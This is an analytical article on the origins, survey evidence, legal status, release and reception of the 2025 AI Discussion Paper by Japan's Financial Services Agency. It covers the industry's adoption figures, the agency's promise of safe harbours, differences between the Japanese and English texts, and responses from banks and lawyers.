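# Japan's Financial Services Agency and its 2025 AI Discussion Paper: origins, drafting and reception

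## Why the FSA wrote a paper on AI

The *AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.0)* (2025) is a non-binding document by Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and securities firms. In it, the FSA describes how financial firms use artificial intelligence and the obstacles they face, encourages them to use it more, and asks for comments. The FSA published the Japanese text on 4 March 2025 and the English one on 10 April, according to its release notice, *Publication of AI Discussion Paper* (2025). It drew on a voluntary survey of firms from the autumn of 2024, on interviews, and on the work of international financial bodies.

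### The agency and its documents

The FSA designs financial regulation, inspects and supervises firms, and takes part in international regulatory talks. In its early years, with bad loans mounting and financial institutions failing, it set out to keep the financial system stable, protect customers, and keep markets fair and transparent. In *JFSA's Supervisory Approaches* (2018), its general policy on inspection and supervision, the agency called these tasks necessary but not sufficient, and said it now wanted to balance stability with the flow of finance to businesses, protection with convenience for customers, and fair markets with lively ones. Officials also wrote of "failures of the authorities", meaning the harm a regulator can do by intervening too much, needlessly restricting firms' own ideas, or leaving firms unable to predict its decisions. An agency that thinks this way can treat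 a bank's reluctance to adopt a new technology as partly its own concern.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passes financial laws, and the Cabinet Office, to which the FSA belongs, fills in detail through ordinances. Firms must comply with both the laws and the ordinances. Below these are the FSA's supervisory guidelines, in which the agency explains how it interprets and applies the law and sets out its procedures for licences and sanctions. The guidelines are not legislation, but a firm that wants to keep its licence has good reason to follow them closely.

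For years inspectors also worked from a manual, a long checklist that firms used as a model for their internal rules. In the 2018 policy the FSA announced that it would abolish the manual. It feared that firms were following the checklist as a formality, and that some were using the rules they had written to satisfy it as an excuse not to change.

Discussion papers were part of what the agency put in its place. The FSA would use them for subjects on which its thinking had not yet settled, would label them clearly as material for discussion, and might turn the ideas into principles once they had matured. It promised that its supervisors would not apply individual points mechanically or as a checklist, and that it would not expect firms to rewrite their internal rules whenever a paper appeared. In the English version of an early paper on compliance risk, the FSA said the series was meant to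 ease dialogue with financial institutions. Another discussion paper, the FSA's 2019 draft on IT governance, collected issues and practices for that dialogue.

The FSA was already in the habit of consulting others. It received 282 comments from 52 individuals and organisations before it settled the 2018 policy (FSA, 2018).

In its 2018 policy, the FSA envisaged discussion papers mainly as drafts of its approach to supervising a given subject. The AI Discussion Paper is more tentative than such a draft, since the FSA writes that the text does not express its "monitoring viewpoints".

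### The plan of August 2024

Each year the FSA publishes its priorities for the twelve months from July. In *FSA Strategic Priorities July 2024 – June 2025* (2024), released in August 2024, the agency wrote that AI could raise productivity in finance through more efficient work and new services, but acknowledged potential risks to customers and financial stability. It committed to writing a discussion paper that would encourage financial institutions to use AI actively, in a sound and effective way. The FSA (2024) counts any business that holds its licence, approval or registration as a "financial institution", so the encouragement extended well beyond banks. The agency also said it would consider using AI in its own risk analysis and monitoring.

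The FSA's promise of a paper on AI appears in the chapter on economic growth. Cyber risk, money laundering and financial crime are in a separate chapter on stability and trust, so officials from the start saw AI as something to encourage. The FSA opened its survey on 3 October, about a month after it had announced a paper to encourage the use of AI. Firms' answers therefore cannot have been the reason for choosing that aim, although they could still shape the detail.

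The agency used "AI" to mean two different things. The Paper defines conventional AI as systems that learn characteristics and trends from data supplied in advance and then produce answers for new inputs. The FSA includes in this category rule-based systems whose developers derived complex rules from data. Generative AI covers models with very large numbers of parameters (values set during training), such as large language models. These models learn from text, images and other content on the internet and can produce new documents, images, audio or video.

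In the FSA's *Secretariat Briefing Materials* (2025), slides for a public meeting in June 2025, officials explained that financial firms develop conventional AI for a set purpose, usually with their own structured data. Typical uses are credit decisions, fraud detection and predicting which customers will leave. A generative model comes already trained, so a firm can use it to summarise, translate or draft text without supplying any data of its own. The two categories overlap, and chatbots appear under both in the slides. But the distinction helps explain why the FSA wrote the Paper. In it, the agency argued that the need to build custom models had been a considerable hurdle for smaller institutions with limited resources, and that ready-trained models lowered it.

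### Japanese and international policy before the Paper

The Japanese government had already issued general guidance on AI when the FSA wrote its paper. It adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, and in April 2024 the communications ministry and the economy ministry issued the AI Guidelines for Business. These guidelines give developers, providers and users of AI, including financial firms, common guidance on governance. The FSA took from them the idea of "agile governance", in which a firm repeats a cycle of risk analysis, rule-setting, operation and evaluation instead of fixing its procedures in advance.

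In finance, the Center for Financial Industry Information Systems (FISC), a foundation that writes widely used computer safety standards for the industry, published a study of AI on 24 September 2024. The Daiwa Institute of Research, a research firm, summarised the risks FISC identified. A provider might use what staff type into a generative system as training data. Staff might misunderstand a service's settings or use tools their employer had not approved. The output might be false or discriminatory, and it might be impossible to explain how the system produced it. FISC's remedies were as much organisational as technical, and included an AI policy shared across the whole organisation and clear responsibility for AI use. Daiwa's summary also stresses that FISC's safety standards are guidelines, not regulation. They therefore did not settle how the law applied to AI.

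The Bank of Japan, the central bank, surveyed financial institutions in April and May 2024 and published the results that October, while the FSA's own questionnaire was open. The FSA reports that about 60 percent of institutions already used conventional AI and about 30 percent used generative AI. Including institutions that were running trials raised the generative AI share to about 60 percent, and adding those still considering it raised it to about 80 percent. These figures are somewhat at odds with the picture of a hesitant industry. Most institutions were at least experimenting by the spring of 2024, so the FSA could hope mainly to change how far and how fast they continued.

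International bodies were more concerned with the risks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across countries, reported in November 2024, at the G20's request, on how AI could affect financial stability. It pointed to dependence on a few outside suppliers, cyberattacks and weaknesses in the models. It also described herding, in which many traders act on similar signals from AI, so they buy and sell together and prices swing further. False information produced by generative AI could spread on social media and set off a bank run. The FSB asked national authorities to monitor AI more closely, fill gaps in their data and check whether their existing rules were adequate.

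In 2024 the European Union passed the AI Act, a general law that covers financial firms and sets stricter duties for riskier systems. Britain instead left AI regulation to its existing regulators, using their existing powers and guided by five common principles.

Japan's choice became clear in February 2025, a month before the Paper, in an interim report from the Cabinet Office's AI Strategic Council and its study group on AI legislation. The report proposed a mix of law and softer guidance. The government would in principle respect businesses' autonomy and regulate only where their voluntary efforts could not be expected to solve a problem. The stated aim was to make Japan "the world's easiest country to develop and utilize AI". For infrastructure and essential services, including some financial services, the report left responsibility with the ministries already in charge, under existing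 rules. If those rules did not cover new risks, the ministries were to clarify their interpretation first and then consider changes. The FSA, which is responsible for finance, followed the same order of preference in the Paper, putting revised principles and guidelines ahead of new law.

The FSA also took from the interim report the finding that a significantly smaller share of people in Japan than in other countries believed AI was safe to use under current rules. The Paper presents this low confidence as an obstacle to the use of AI. The finding, as the FSA reports it, is equally consistent with people wanting stricter rules. The agency already meant to encourage AI, so it had an obvious reason to prefer the obstacle interpretation.

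In May 2025, two months after the Paper, the Diet passed a law to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technologies. The law came too late to have prompted the Paper, but the government and the agency were moving in the same direction.

### The motive, according to the agency and one of its officials

The FSA gave its reasons in a briefing to other ministries, *On the Publication of the AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.0)* (2025). It said that generative AI was improving fast and that financial firms were looking into it, but some hesitated because of the risks or the rules. AI might in time become a core technology of finance and change firms' business models altogether, so the agency intended to strongly support its sound use. The Paper itself compares AI with the internet. About thirty years earlier, slow connections and fraud had made online financial transactions almost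 unthinkable, yet the internet is now one of the industry's core technologies. The comparison shows that early problems need not be permanent, though not that AI will follow the same course, and the FSA claims only that it might.

Ryosuke Ushida gave a more candid account. He joined the FSA in 2010 and headed its innovation office from 2022 until mid-2025, including when the Paper appeared. The office was the agency's contact point for questions about the Paper. By August 2025, when he wrote about it in the legal journal *Ginko Homu*, he had moved to a post in the FSA's international section.

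Ushida (2025), in *The Current State and Challenges of AI Use by Financial Institutions*, starts from the principle of technology neutrality, under which financial regulation applies to a service and the firm that provides it, whatever technology the firm uses. A bank that refuses a loan has the same legal duties whether a clerk or a model assessed the applicant. A supervisor that follows this principle has no obvious reason to recommend one technology over another, and Ushida concedes that its pushing AI so strongly could be seen as somewhat unusual. He adds that nobody could accurately predict the course of generative AI and that the whole discussion might soon look different. The agency nevertheless judged that the opportunities outweighed the risks. Ushida writes that the agency, led by its senior officials, took a certain amount of risk itself by encouraging AI use in the Paper.

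He also links the decision to Japan's slow start with AI. Citing the government's opinion survey on AI, he notes that individuals and companies in Japan used generative AI less than their counterparts in the United States, China and Germany, partly because the Japanese were so conscious of its dangers. Some financial firms had told the agency that legal worries and a shortage of resources were holding them back. The FSA chose to take the lead in creating conditions for sound use, and promised to try to provide safe harbours by clarifying how existing rules apply. Ushida stresses that AI is a means to better financial services.

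Ushida wrote this account as an insider five months after the event, and he states that his opinions are personal and not the FSA's official view. He had an interest in making the decision look deliberate and a little brave. He does not name the senior officials or estimate the benefits and risks they supposedly weighed. The FSA's August 2024 priorities do support his claim that the wish to encourage AI use came from the agency and came early, but his account is the only source for the claim that officials knowingly took a risk. When the FSA announced a revised version in March 2026, it described the paper's original purpose simply as promoting sound use of AI and supporting constructive dialogue with financial institutions (*Publication Of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)*, 2026, reproduced by Mondo Visione).

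A second article from the same month, written for the financial weekly *Kinyu Zaisei Jijo*, is less flattering to the agency. In *Directions for Public-Private Cooperation to Promote the Sound Use of AI in Finance*, Ushida (2025) admits that the Paper's contents had not gone through an open process such as a council of outside experts. The FSA had published its own analysis and intended course to find out what everyone else thought of them.

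## The survey and interviews behind the paper

The FSA posted a questionnaire and interviewed people privately instead of convening an expert council or holding public hearings. Japanese officials call such interviews *hiaringu*, from the English "hearing". The Paper mentions interviews with some financial institutions and some of the technology vendors that supply them. Ushida adds experts to the list and recalls that many people gave their views. Neither the Paper nor his article gives the number of interviews, the names of the participants or the questions.

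The firms influenced the Paper's form as well as its contents. According to Ushida, they asked for plenty of concrete examples to help them plan their next steps, and the agency tried to be as specific as it could. The Paper therefore includes many short cases. One firm put a friendly AI assistant into Slack, the messaging service its staff already used. Another added a column of reasons to AI-generated lists of sales prospects so that staff would accept the recommendations.

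In October 2024, soon after posting the questionnaire on its website, the FSA urged regional banks to respond at meetings with two of their associations, and promised to publish the answers without identifying individual firms. It also told them about the planned paper and its aim, so at least these banks knew which way the agency was leaning before the survey closed.

### Who replied

The FSA received 130 replies. It reports that deposit-taking institutions, such as banks, made up 40.0 percent of the sample (52 firms). Financial instruments business operators, a legal category that includes securities companies, made up 16.9 percent (22 firms), and insurers 11.5 percent (15 firms). The other 41 included moneylenders, credit rating agencies, issuers of prepaid payment instruments and audit firms.

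The survey's response rate can't be calculated because the FSA doesn't say how many firms it invited. It posted the questionnaire openly, so there may never have been a fixed list. In its Japanese slides, the FSA writes that 130 companies replied, but in the English slides it describes them as the survey's "target group", as if every firm it approached had answered. The 130 companies were a small part of the industry. In its October notes for the regional banks, the FSA counted 1,049 firms on just one of its lists, which covers businesses that had adopted its principles on putting customers first.

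The adoption figures are probably too high for the industry as a whole, because firms with an AI team and AI work to report had more reason to fill in the questionnaire. How much too high is unknown. The figures on demand for clearer rules may also be too high, since firms with complaints about regulation had a reason to reply too. The FSA cautions that its headline adoption figure applies only to the firms that answered.

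The agency did not analyse the answers in detail by sector or size. It explains that the survey was voluntary, some sectors sent many more replies than others, the questions were not specific to any sector, and it saw no significant differences between sectors. The last reason carries little weight because, with groups this small, the survey could easily have missed real differences between banks and insurers. With 15 insurers, one firm's answer changes the result by almost seven percentage points. Even in a random sample of 15 firms, a result of 50 percent would be compatible with a true figure of anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent in a large sector.

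The published results are not broken down by institution size, so they cannot be used to test the FSA's argument that ready-trained models help small institutions. Ushida reports that after the Paper came out, small institutions told the agency they lacked the money and staff for AI even when they wanted to try it.

### What firms did with AI in late 2024

Over 90 percent of the 130 firms already used conventional or generative AI in some way. The FSA asked these firms how they used generative AI, and the exact percentages it reports are consistent with a group of 121 firms, or 93 percent of the sample. The firm counts in the table are based on that total.

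| Answers of AI-using firms, October–November 2024 | Share of 121 | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may use generative AI** | | |
| General staff across the firm | 71.1% | 86 |
| Staff in certain departments only | 14.9% | 18 |
| Nobody yet, or the firm is still deciding | 12.4% | 15 |
| Other | 1.7% | 2 |
| **Use since introduction** | | |
| More active now than at first | 38.8% | 47 |
| Steady | 30.6% | 37 |
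| Frequent at first, low now | 7.4% | 9 |
| Not yet introduced | 10.7% | 13 |
| Other | 12.4% | 15 |

At least 104 firms let some or all of their staff use generative AI. That is 86 percent of the firms that use AI and 80 percent of all those that replied.

More than 70 percent of firms had introduced generative AI for each of three tasks: summarising documents, translation and proofreading. The FSA does not make clear whether this is a share of the whole sample (at least 92 firms) or of the AI users (at least 85). Ushida puts summarising and translation at close to 80 percent of respondents. Around 40 percent used generative AI to search for internal information, such as answers to common staff questions.

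About half of the firms used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT without customizing them or connecting them to internal data. Many were using or considering more tailored systems, such as those built with retrieval-augmented generation or fine-tuning. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question, while fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected data. The questionnaire combined "using" and "considering" in a single answer, so the results cannot show how many firms had a tailored system running.

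Few firms used generative AI directly with customers. Most kept it to internal work, although more than half said they would look into customer services later. In call centres it helped staff, who decided what to tell the customer. Some firms told the FSA that this greatly helped new employees but added little for experienced ones, and credited it with a fall in staff turnover. Firms also used it to draft *ringisho*, the internal documents that Japanese staff use to seek approval for decisions such as loans, and most required a person to be involved. A few fintech companies showed AI output directly to customers, for example as advice on life planning. Here too the questionnaire combined existing services and plans in one answer, so there is no exact count.

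Firms used conventional AI mainly to turn paper documents into text, find information, answer customers and support marketing. How well it worked depended on their data. Quite a few firms with long records of loan repayments found that a model alone could assess credit fairly accurately. But some firms that built their own models to detect money laundering had too little training data and decided not to use the models.

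Fewer than 60 percent of firms used conventional AI even for common tasks such as document conversion and customer service, while 70 percent used generative AI for summarising and translation. The FSA concludes from these figures that generative AI had the higher adoption rate overall. This does not follow, because the figures are for single tasks. If different firms use conventional AI for different tasks, the share that uses it for at least one task can be much larger than the share that uses it for any particular task.

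### The Bank of Japan's lower figures

The Bank of Japan's survey from the spring of 2024 found lower use of generative AI. About 30 percent of its respondents were using it, or 60 percent including trials, while 80 percent of the FSA's sample let staff use it half a year later. The central bank also found that conventional AI was well ahead of generative AI, the reverse of the FSA's order.

Some of the gap must reflect growth, since firms were adopting generative AI quickly in 2024, but the samples also differ. The Bank of Japan surveyed deposit-taking and similar institutions that it does business with. Such institutions made up only two fifths of the FSA's volunteers, which also included fintech companies. The questions may have differed as well, so a firm that lets staff try out a chatbot could count as a user in one survey and as running a trial in the other. The difference between the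 two figures is therefore not a measure of growth. For banks, the Bank of Japan's results are probably the better guide to use in spring 2024, because they come from a more uniform group.

The FSA cites the Bank of Japan's survey as a sign that AI was spreading rapidly, although the figures it quotes are all from one date. Readers of the English Paper can also confuse the two surveys, because in it the FSA calls its own questionnaire a survey on the "Use and Risk Management of Generative AI". That name resembles the title of the Bank of Japan's report, not the questionnaire's Japanese title.

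### What held firms back

Firms lacked good data for both kinds of AI. About half named the supply or quality of training data as a problem, and a little over 40 percent named the choice of suitable outside suppliers. One firm told the FSA that it had tried retrieval-augmented generation without success because its files still contained outdated internal rules. Others found the expense hard to justify because the benefits were difficult to predict and vendors mostly charged by use, so a popular tool could become expensive.

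Generative AI also made some existing problems worse, and more firms named the protection of personal data than any other. Firms had trouble explaining why a model gave a particular answer, detecting bias, and testing a system that may respond differently to the same question. They were short of specialists, and some reported that employees were reluctant to cooperate because they feared losing their jobs. The main new problem was hallucination, in which a model produces statements with no basis in real data. Firms usually dealt with it by having a person review the output.

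A fair number of firms replied that their existing internal rules largely covered AI, and some thought the same of their security controls. Others had no rules for conventional AI because they had hardly used it, and wrote their first AI rules when they introduced generative AI.

The FSA also asked what firms wanted from it. Many asked the agency to clarify how existing rules apply to AI. They also wanted more consistent rules between countries and chances to exchange views with officials. The subjects on which they most wanted clarity were, in order:

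1. personal data protection;
2. IT governance, meaning how a firm's management directs and controls its computer systems;
3. model risk management, meaning how a firm guards against harm from faulty or misused models;
4. cybersecurity.

The FSA shows this ranking as a bar chart without percentages, so the gap between first and fourth place is uncertain. Customer protection and money laundering were also possible answers but did not make the top four.

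Firms were unsure how the law on personal data applied when they trained a model on customer data, typed such data into a prompt, outsourced development, or used a service with servers abroad. A separate body, the Personal Information Protection Commission, issues guidance on that law, so the FSA could not settle the firms' first concern by itself.

Much of this detail comes from written comments and interviews, and the FSA does not name the firms. Anonymity probably made them franker. One conceded that its safeguards could not fully block hostile inputs to its chatbot, which few banks would say publicly. But outsiders cannot check the remarks or tell whether several come from the same firm. The FSA also knew who the interviewees were, so licensed firms had a reason to describe their controls favourably to their own supervisor.

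Some of the FSA's broader observations have the same weakness. The agency gathered from its conversations with firms that those whose managers took more interest in AI had made more progress with it. This is plausible and supports the FSA's advice that senior managers should lead the work, but it is just as possible that early successes made the managers interested.

### Newer evidence, without new figures

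All of the FSA's adoption figures describe October and November 2024. The FSA's *AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026) keeps these figures and adds the year of the survey to the headings, but it reports no new survey by the agency. It mentions that the Bank of Japan published a second survey in September 2025 but doesn't quote the adoption rates.

The new material comes from the Forum, the series of meetings from June to December 2025. Unlike the interviews, these meetings were open to anyone. The FSA (2025) planned to stream them on YouTube and to vary the speakers by subject.

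The clearest change was in services for customers. The FSA writes that firms hardly used generative AI in these services when it ran the survey, but had since begun to offer or plan some of limited scope. Some firms built it into call-centre work and sales support during 2024 and 2025. From August 2025, one service used an avatar with generative AI to answer customers' questions and handle procedures such as a change of address. Firms planning such services described similar precautions, including filtering answers, recording conversations and letting customers switch to a human.

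Participants also discussed AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking a series of actions on their own. One firm was already building a platform to monitor its agents' performance, costs and access rights. The speakers, like the volunteers of 2024, were probably among the keener users, so their examples don't show how many firms were doing similar work. The Forum also heard that, according to an overseas report by MIT NANDA, 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots worldwide had failed to reach regular operation.

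## What the paper says it is, and how it was released

The FSA wrote the Paper to start a discussion, and changed no rules. The Paper does not explain how existing rules apply to AI, although many firms had asked the FSA to do so in the 2024 survey.

### No new rules, but some expectations

The FSA writes that the Paper does not set out "monitoring viewpoints" (what its supervisors look at when they assess a firm) or specific actions that it expects of firms. The longest chapter covers the problems of AI, but the FSA says firms need not solve all of them before they adopt AI, because the degree of risk depends on what a firm uses AI for and how it installs the system. The FSA adds that the analysis is preliminary and does not "immediately require" any particular action, so a bank that ignored the Paper would not break any rule by doing so.

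The word "immediately" leaves the agency room to ask for more later, and parts of the text already read like requests. The FSA writes that firms should closely involve senior managers when considering AI, and that they need to treat data platforms as an important management issue. One section, on initiatives "expected" of businesses, covers redesigning work around AI and helping departments find uses for it. Elsewhere the FSA suggests that firms keep a list of their important AI models. It also plans to keep discussing with firms whether they manage the risks properly, and because it supervises them, they have good reason to prepare answers.

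The Paper was also meant for supervisors. On 23 April 2025, Parliamentary Vice-Minister Nishino asked the heads of the Local Finance Bureaus to use it as a reference in their work and to support firms' efforts with AI, according to the FSA's newsletter *Access FSA* (2025). The bureaus are part of the Ministry of Finance but inspect and supervise regional institutions on the FSA's behalf. Three weeks later, in slides for other ministries, the FSA listed monitoring the issues raised in the Paper among its next steps. The Paper was still not a rulebook, and Nishino had not asked the bureaus to check firms against it. But the disclaimer about monitoring applied to the March 2025 text, and the agency remained free to ask firms about the same subjects in its supervision.

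Existing law continues to apply in full, under the principle of technology neutrality. Firms had most wanted clarification on four subjects, ranging from personal data to cybersecurity. The FSA says it will encourage them to follow the existing laws, guidelines and principles on these subjects, which is a little circular because firms had asked how those rules apply. The agency argues that AI is changing too fast for it to commit to a specific response.

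### The risk of not taking action

The FSA sees reason to act because AI may become a core technology of finance, as the internet did, and could then change how financial firms compete. In that case, a firm that didn't use AI would fall behind and, in the medium to long term, struggle to offer good services. The FSA says managers should therefore weigh this risk along with the risks of using AI.

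It is reasonable to consider the losses from doing nothing. Their size depends on whether AI follows the internet's course, and the FSA chose to compare AI with a technology that succeeded. The Paper opens with a reminder that AI has been through many cycles of boom and bust. The comparison also leaves out timing. Banks that waited in the 1990s until connections were faster and safer may have lost very little, and the FSA gives no evidence either way.

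The FSA writes that AI's benefits are likely to "greatly outweigh" its risks, but gives no source or estimate. In the Japanese text, the FSA attributes this view to unnamed others. The rest of the Paper offers only indirect support. Wide adoption shows that many firms thought AI worth trying, and some told the agency that it had helped considerably with programming and in call centres. One of the few performance measures is for a translation system that the FSA helped a national research institute develop in 2022. Nearly half of its translations reached the top grade, comparable to the work of specialist financial translators. The Paper has no figures for profits, losses from errors or results for customers, so it cannot show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

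Some of the evidence even favours waiting. Firms told the FSA that AI systems may soon become obsolete, and the agency stresses how easily a firm can install a ready-trained model. A firm that waits could therefore buy a better system later and catch up. The best argument against waiting is that a firm cannot buy clean data, trained staff or redesigned procedures in the same way, and may need years to develop them. The FSA discusses each of these at length but does not use them to explain why delay would be harmful.

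Even if adopting AI is right for each firm, it may not be right for the financial system, because some dangers, such as herding, grow as more firms use similar models. The risk of not taking action is a reason for a bank's managers to look seriously at AI, but a regulator cannot infer from it how much AI the system can safely absorb.

### The promise of safe harbours

A safe harbour is an assurance that the authorities will not treat conduct within stated limits as a breach. In the Paper, the FSA promises only to "make efforts" to provide safe harbours by clarifying the rules. The Paper sets no such limits, so it grants no safe harbour. The agency also promises that its administrative actions will not unduly discourage firms, and that it will deal with problems through dialogue. This is a statement of how officials intend to behave, which a firm could not use as a defence.

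For firms that could not wait, the FSA pointed to two existing services. The Fintech Support Desk answers questions about financial law from firms with new products or plans. It received 2,380 enquiries between its opening in 2015 and December 2024. Some were about AI in investment advice, chatbots and insurance processing, though the FSA does not state how many. The Desk aims to reply quickly but does not reply in writing. For a written answer, the FSA suggests a separate government scheme for "grey zones", in which a business can ask whether a rule covers its plan. The FSA's website also lists a no-action letter system, another way to ask about a plan in advance, but the agency does not mention it in the Paper.

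The second service, the Fintech Proof-of-Concept Hub, is for trials without precedent. The FSA forms a team to support the trial, brings in other ministries where necessary, and publishes the results, including its legal findings. Its example of an AI project dates from 2018, before today's generative models. Firms tested whether AI could check what staff told customers when selling financial products and find complaints in conversation records.

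The FSA says it would first use dialogue with firms to find out whether the existing requirements are clear enough and deal with the risks. If it found a serious gap, it would consider revising its principles and guidelines. It would consider legislation only where it could not expect firms to solve the problem voluntarily. This order lets the agency respond quickly and change course easily. But someone first has to show that voluntary efforts are not enough, and customers may be harmed before then. The FSA does not say what evidence it would need.

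### What a bank with a chatbot could rely on

Nothing in the Paper forbids a regional bank, for example, from putting a generative chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about accounts, fees and loans, although most firms at the time kept a member of staff between the model and the customer. The FSA notes that people make mistakes too, and that it "may not be appropriate" to demand that AI never make one. It encourages firms to explore generative AI without excessive restraint, taking account of the use, the state of the technology and how far the public accepts AI.

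The bank could also copy other firms' precautions. Some firms had their systems search internal documents, show the source of each answer and indicate when the search had found nothing. But these firms had designed the checks for employees, who can look at the source and judge whether the answer is right. Customers are less able to do that, so the same precautions would protect the bank less well.

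None of this would help much if the chatbot told a customer that an early withdrawal was free when the bank charged a fee. The bank would have the same duties as if a clerk had given the answer. The FSA doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, the wording of a warning, or a test the bank could pass in advance. Its tolerant remark about mistakes suggests how supervisors may react, but doesn't determine what the bank owes the customer.

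If customers asked the chatbot which fund to buy, the bank would need to know whether the answers counted as regulated investment advice. The Support Desk had received questions about advice services and chatbots, but the FSA does not report its answers. The bank could telephone for a quick opinion, though a cautious board might want it in writing. Customers would also type in personal details, which are a matter for the Personal Information Protection Commission. The FSA acknowledges that it needs other ministries' help with copyright and competition law. The Paper could help the bank's staff win their managers' support for a chatbot, but it gave the bank's lawyers little help with these legal questions.

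### The release

The FSA published the Japanese text on 4 March 2025, during Japan Fintech Week, which the agency organises to promote the country's financial technology industry. On the same day it opened FIN/SUM, a four-day conference in Tokyo that it runs with the newspaper company Nikkei. The programme for that day includes Prime Minister Ishiba (by video), Finance Minister Kato (who was also responsible for the FSA), State Minister Seto and the FSA's commissioner, Hideki Ito. The next morning the agency held a panel on the right balance between people and AI. In its newsletter, the FSA reports that Kato, Seto and Ito gave messages at the conference about the use of AI, but not that they presented the Paper. Nishino discussed the Paper in his April speech to the bureau heads and told them that its points could change significantly.

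The English text followed on 10 April, with a revised summary. The FSA invited comments by email and ruled out comments by telephone. It set no deadline in the release notice or the Paper. Officials repeated the invitation, again without a deadline, in the 28 April issue of *アクセスFSA* (2025), the Japanese edition of the newsletter. They promised to take the comments into account when considering future measures, but did not promise to publish or answer them.

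The AI paper had no public draft. By contrast, the agency published a draft of another discussion paper, on how firms should test their defences against money laundering, and collected public comments before finalising it on 31 March 2025. It also released the results of that consultation. The AI paper's open-ended invitation to comment suited a document that the agency meant to revise, but it also left officials free to decide how much to disclose about the replies.

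The FSA used stronger language in its slides for other ministries, dated 14 May, than in the Paper. In March it had written that firms should fully recognise the risk of not taking action, but in the slides it wrote that the time had come for them to be strongly aware of it. It also wrote that it provides safe harbours, when earlier it had promised only to try. Japanese slides often use clipped phrases, so the agency may have dropped the words about trying just to save space. But it also left out the disclaimer about monitoring and the principle of technology neutrality, and an official who saw only the slides could easily have thought that the safe harbours already existed. The slides also contain a timetable, with public-private meetings from June to December 2025 and an updated Paper by about March 2026.

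### Differences between the Japanese and English texts

The two versions agree on the Paper's legal status, but several smaller differences affect how firmly the agency seems to hold a view or what it seems to want from firms.

| Subject | Japanese text (in translation) | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | Some have pointed out that this is likely | "It is also noted" that this is likely |
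| Low public confidence in AI | An example of people's hesitation | A cause that "hinders" the use of AI |
| Future business models | It is important that managers discuss them | Firms "need to" discuss them |
| Agile governance | One important idea | "Crucial" |
| Data security and privacy | Firms must comply with the rules | AI requires "advanced governance" |
| Risks of outside suppliers | Include risks to economic security | Economic security is missing |
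| When to legislate | Government policy is to do so only where voluntary efforts are not enough | "Government" is missing, and "self-regulation" replaces "voluntary efforts" |

Foreign firms could conclude from some of these changes that the FSA expected more of them than it had stated in Japanese. The line on data security and privacy could have the opposite effect, because it presents a duty to obey rules as a matter of good management. Overseas technology suppliers would have wanted to know about the risk to economic security, which can include a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. "Self-regulation" is also misleading, since in finance it often means rules that an industry body writes and enforces, while the Japanese phrase covers any voluntary effort. The FSA restored the reference to government policy in its English newsletter. These changes look like translation slips, and there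 is no sign that the agency wanted to give foreign readers a different message.

The agency's favourite phrase also changed in English. In Japanese it is the risk of not taking up a challenge, which the FSA explains as being left behind by innovation. In the English release notice it is the "risk of inaction", and the cause given is "technological stagnation", which suggests that the technology itself had stopped improving.

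The most practical difference between the Japanese and English versions is the deadline for setting up a public-private study group, which became the Forum. In Japanese, the FSA promised to set it up within its current *jimu nendo*, the agency's working year from July to June, which meant by the end of June 2025. The English translation says "within the current fiscal year". Japan's fiscal year ends on 31 March, so anyone who read the English version when it came out would have thought either that the FSA had already missed the deadline or that it had until March 2026. Later that month, the agency's English newsletter used the better translation "program year" and gave June as the starting date, which is when the Forum began.

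## How industry, lawyers and commentators responded

Firms gave their fullest public response to the Paper at the Forum, which the FSA opened on 18 June 2025. Officials had also received comments directly, and they summed these up in one line of their slides for the meeting by saying that many people wanted the agency to share examples of what firms were doing.

### The Forum's first meeting

The FSA gave 14 bodies a turn to speak. Its list of participants has 48 organisations, including banks, insurers, technology suppliers, trade associations, one law firm and the Bank of Japan. It includes no university and no consumer organisation to represent the people a chatbot's mistakes would affect. Members of the public who watched online are not listed.

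The Japanese Bankers Association reported that banks offered little generative AI directly to customers because of the risks. It also adopted the FSA's idea of the risk of not taking action, and described it more specifically than the Paper did. It said that banks that held back could become less competitive, lose digital contact with customers, lose good staff, work less efficiently and fall behind in fighting financial crime. The point about crime is the strongest of these, because fraudsters will use AI whether or not banks do. The association gave no figures for these losses, and it was repeating the FSA's phrase at an FSA meeting.

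Members of the Regional Banks Association of Japan were short of staff, training data and money, and were unsure whether entering personal data into an AI service counted as passing it to a third party. The association asked the FSA and the Forum to set out use cases and ways of dealing with such problems.

Ehime Bank, a regional bank with 1,255 employees, listed the Paper among the references it consulted before giving all its branches a generative AI system in April 2025. The Paper may have helped the bank prepare, but it did not prompt the project, since the head office had been testing the system since September 2024, six months before the Paper came out.

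The insurer Meiji Yasuda Life had offered its head-office staff an AI assistant since June 2023, but it told the Forum that it lacked expertise and adequate means of checking AI output. It asked the FSA to bring firms together to share examples, to consult carefully before making any rules, and to keep them consistent with rules abroad.

Consistency matters even more to the International Bankers Association of Japan, because its roughly 70 members are foreign financial firms that mostly use systems chosen by their head offices. On its slide, the association highlighted the FSA's sentence on the need for firms to monitor AI output for hallucinations and copyright infringement, but did not argue for or against it. The FSA kept the sentence in Version 1.1.

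A group of asset managers presented a survey of its members, in which one Japanese firm said suppliers were adding generative AI to software that firms already subscribed to. Staff could therefore be using generative AI without knowing it, and internal rules may not catch this.

The agency separately received complaints from small institutions that they lacked money and staff. Ushida conceded that even simple uses of ready-made tools took some work. A firm might need a contract that stops the supplier from training on the firm's data, rules on what staff may type in, and logs for tracing accidents. He hoped larger firms would share their experience at the Forum on subjects where they did not compete.

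### How lawyers treated a text without legal force

In August 2025, two lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, one of Japan's largest law firms, published advice based on Version 1.0. In *Legal Risk Management and Governance Framework for the Use of AI*, Fukuoka and Yamamoto (2025) acknowledge that no express legal requirements define AI governance, so each institution has to design its own. They list in detail what to include, in six areas from the role of senior management to staff training.

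The lawyers' wording is firmer than the FSA's in places. They conclude from the passage on the risk of not taking action that institutions "must take a proactive stance toward the adoption of AI". The FSA suggested that firms might keep a list of their important AI models, and the lawyers call such a list a key countermeasure. In practice they use the Paper as a standard for good management, but they do not present it as law. They also warn that good AI governance does not guarantee compliance with the law, and that rigid checklists can turn risk management into a formality, which is much the same reason the FSA abolished its inspection manual.

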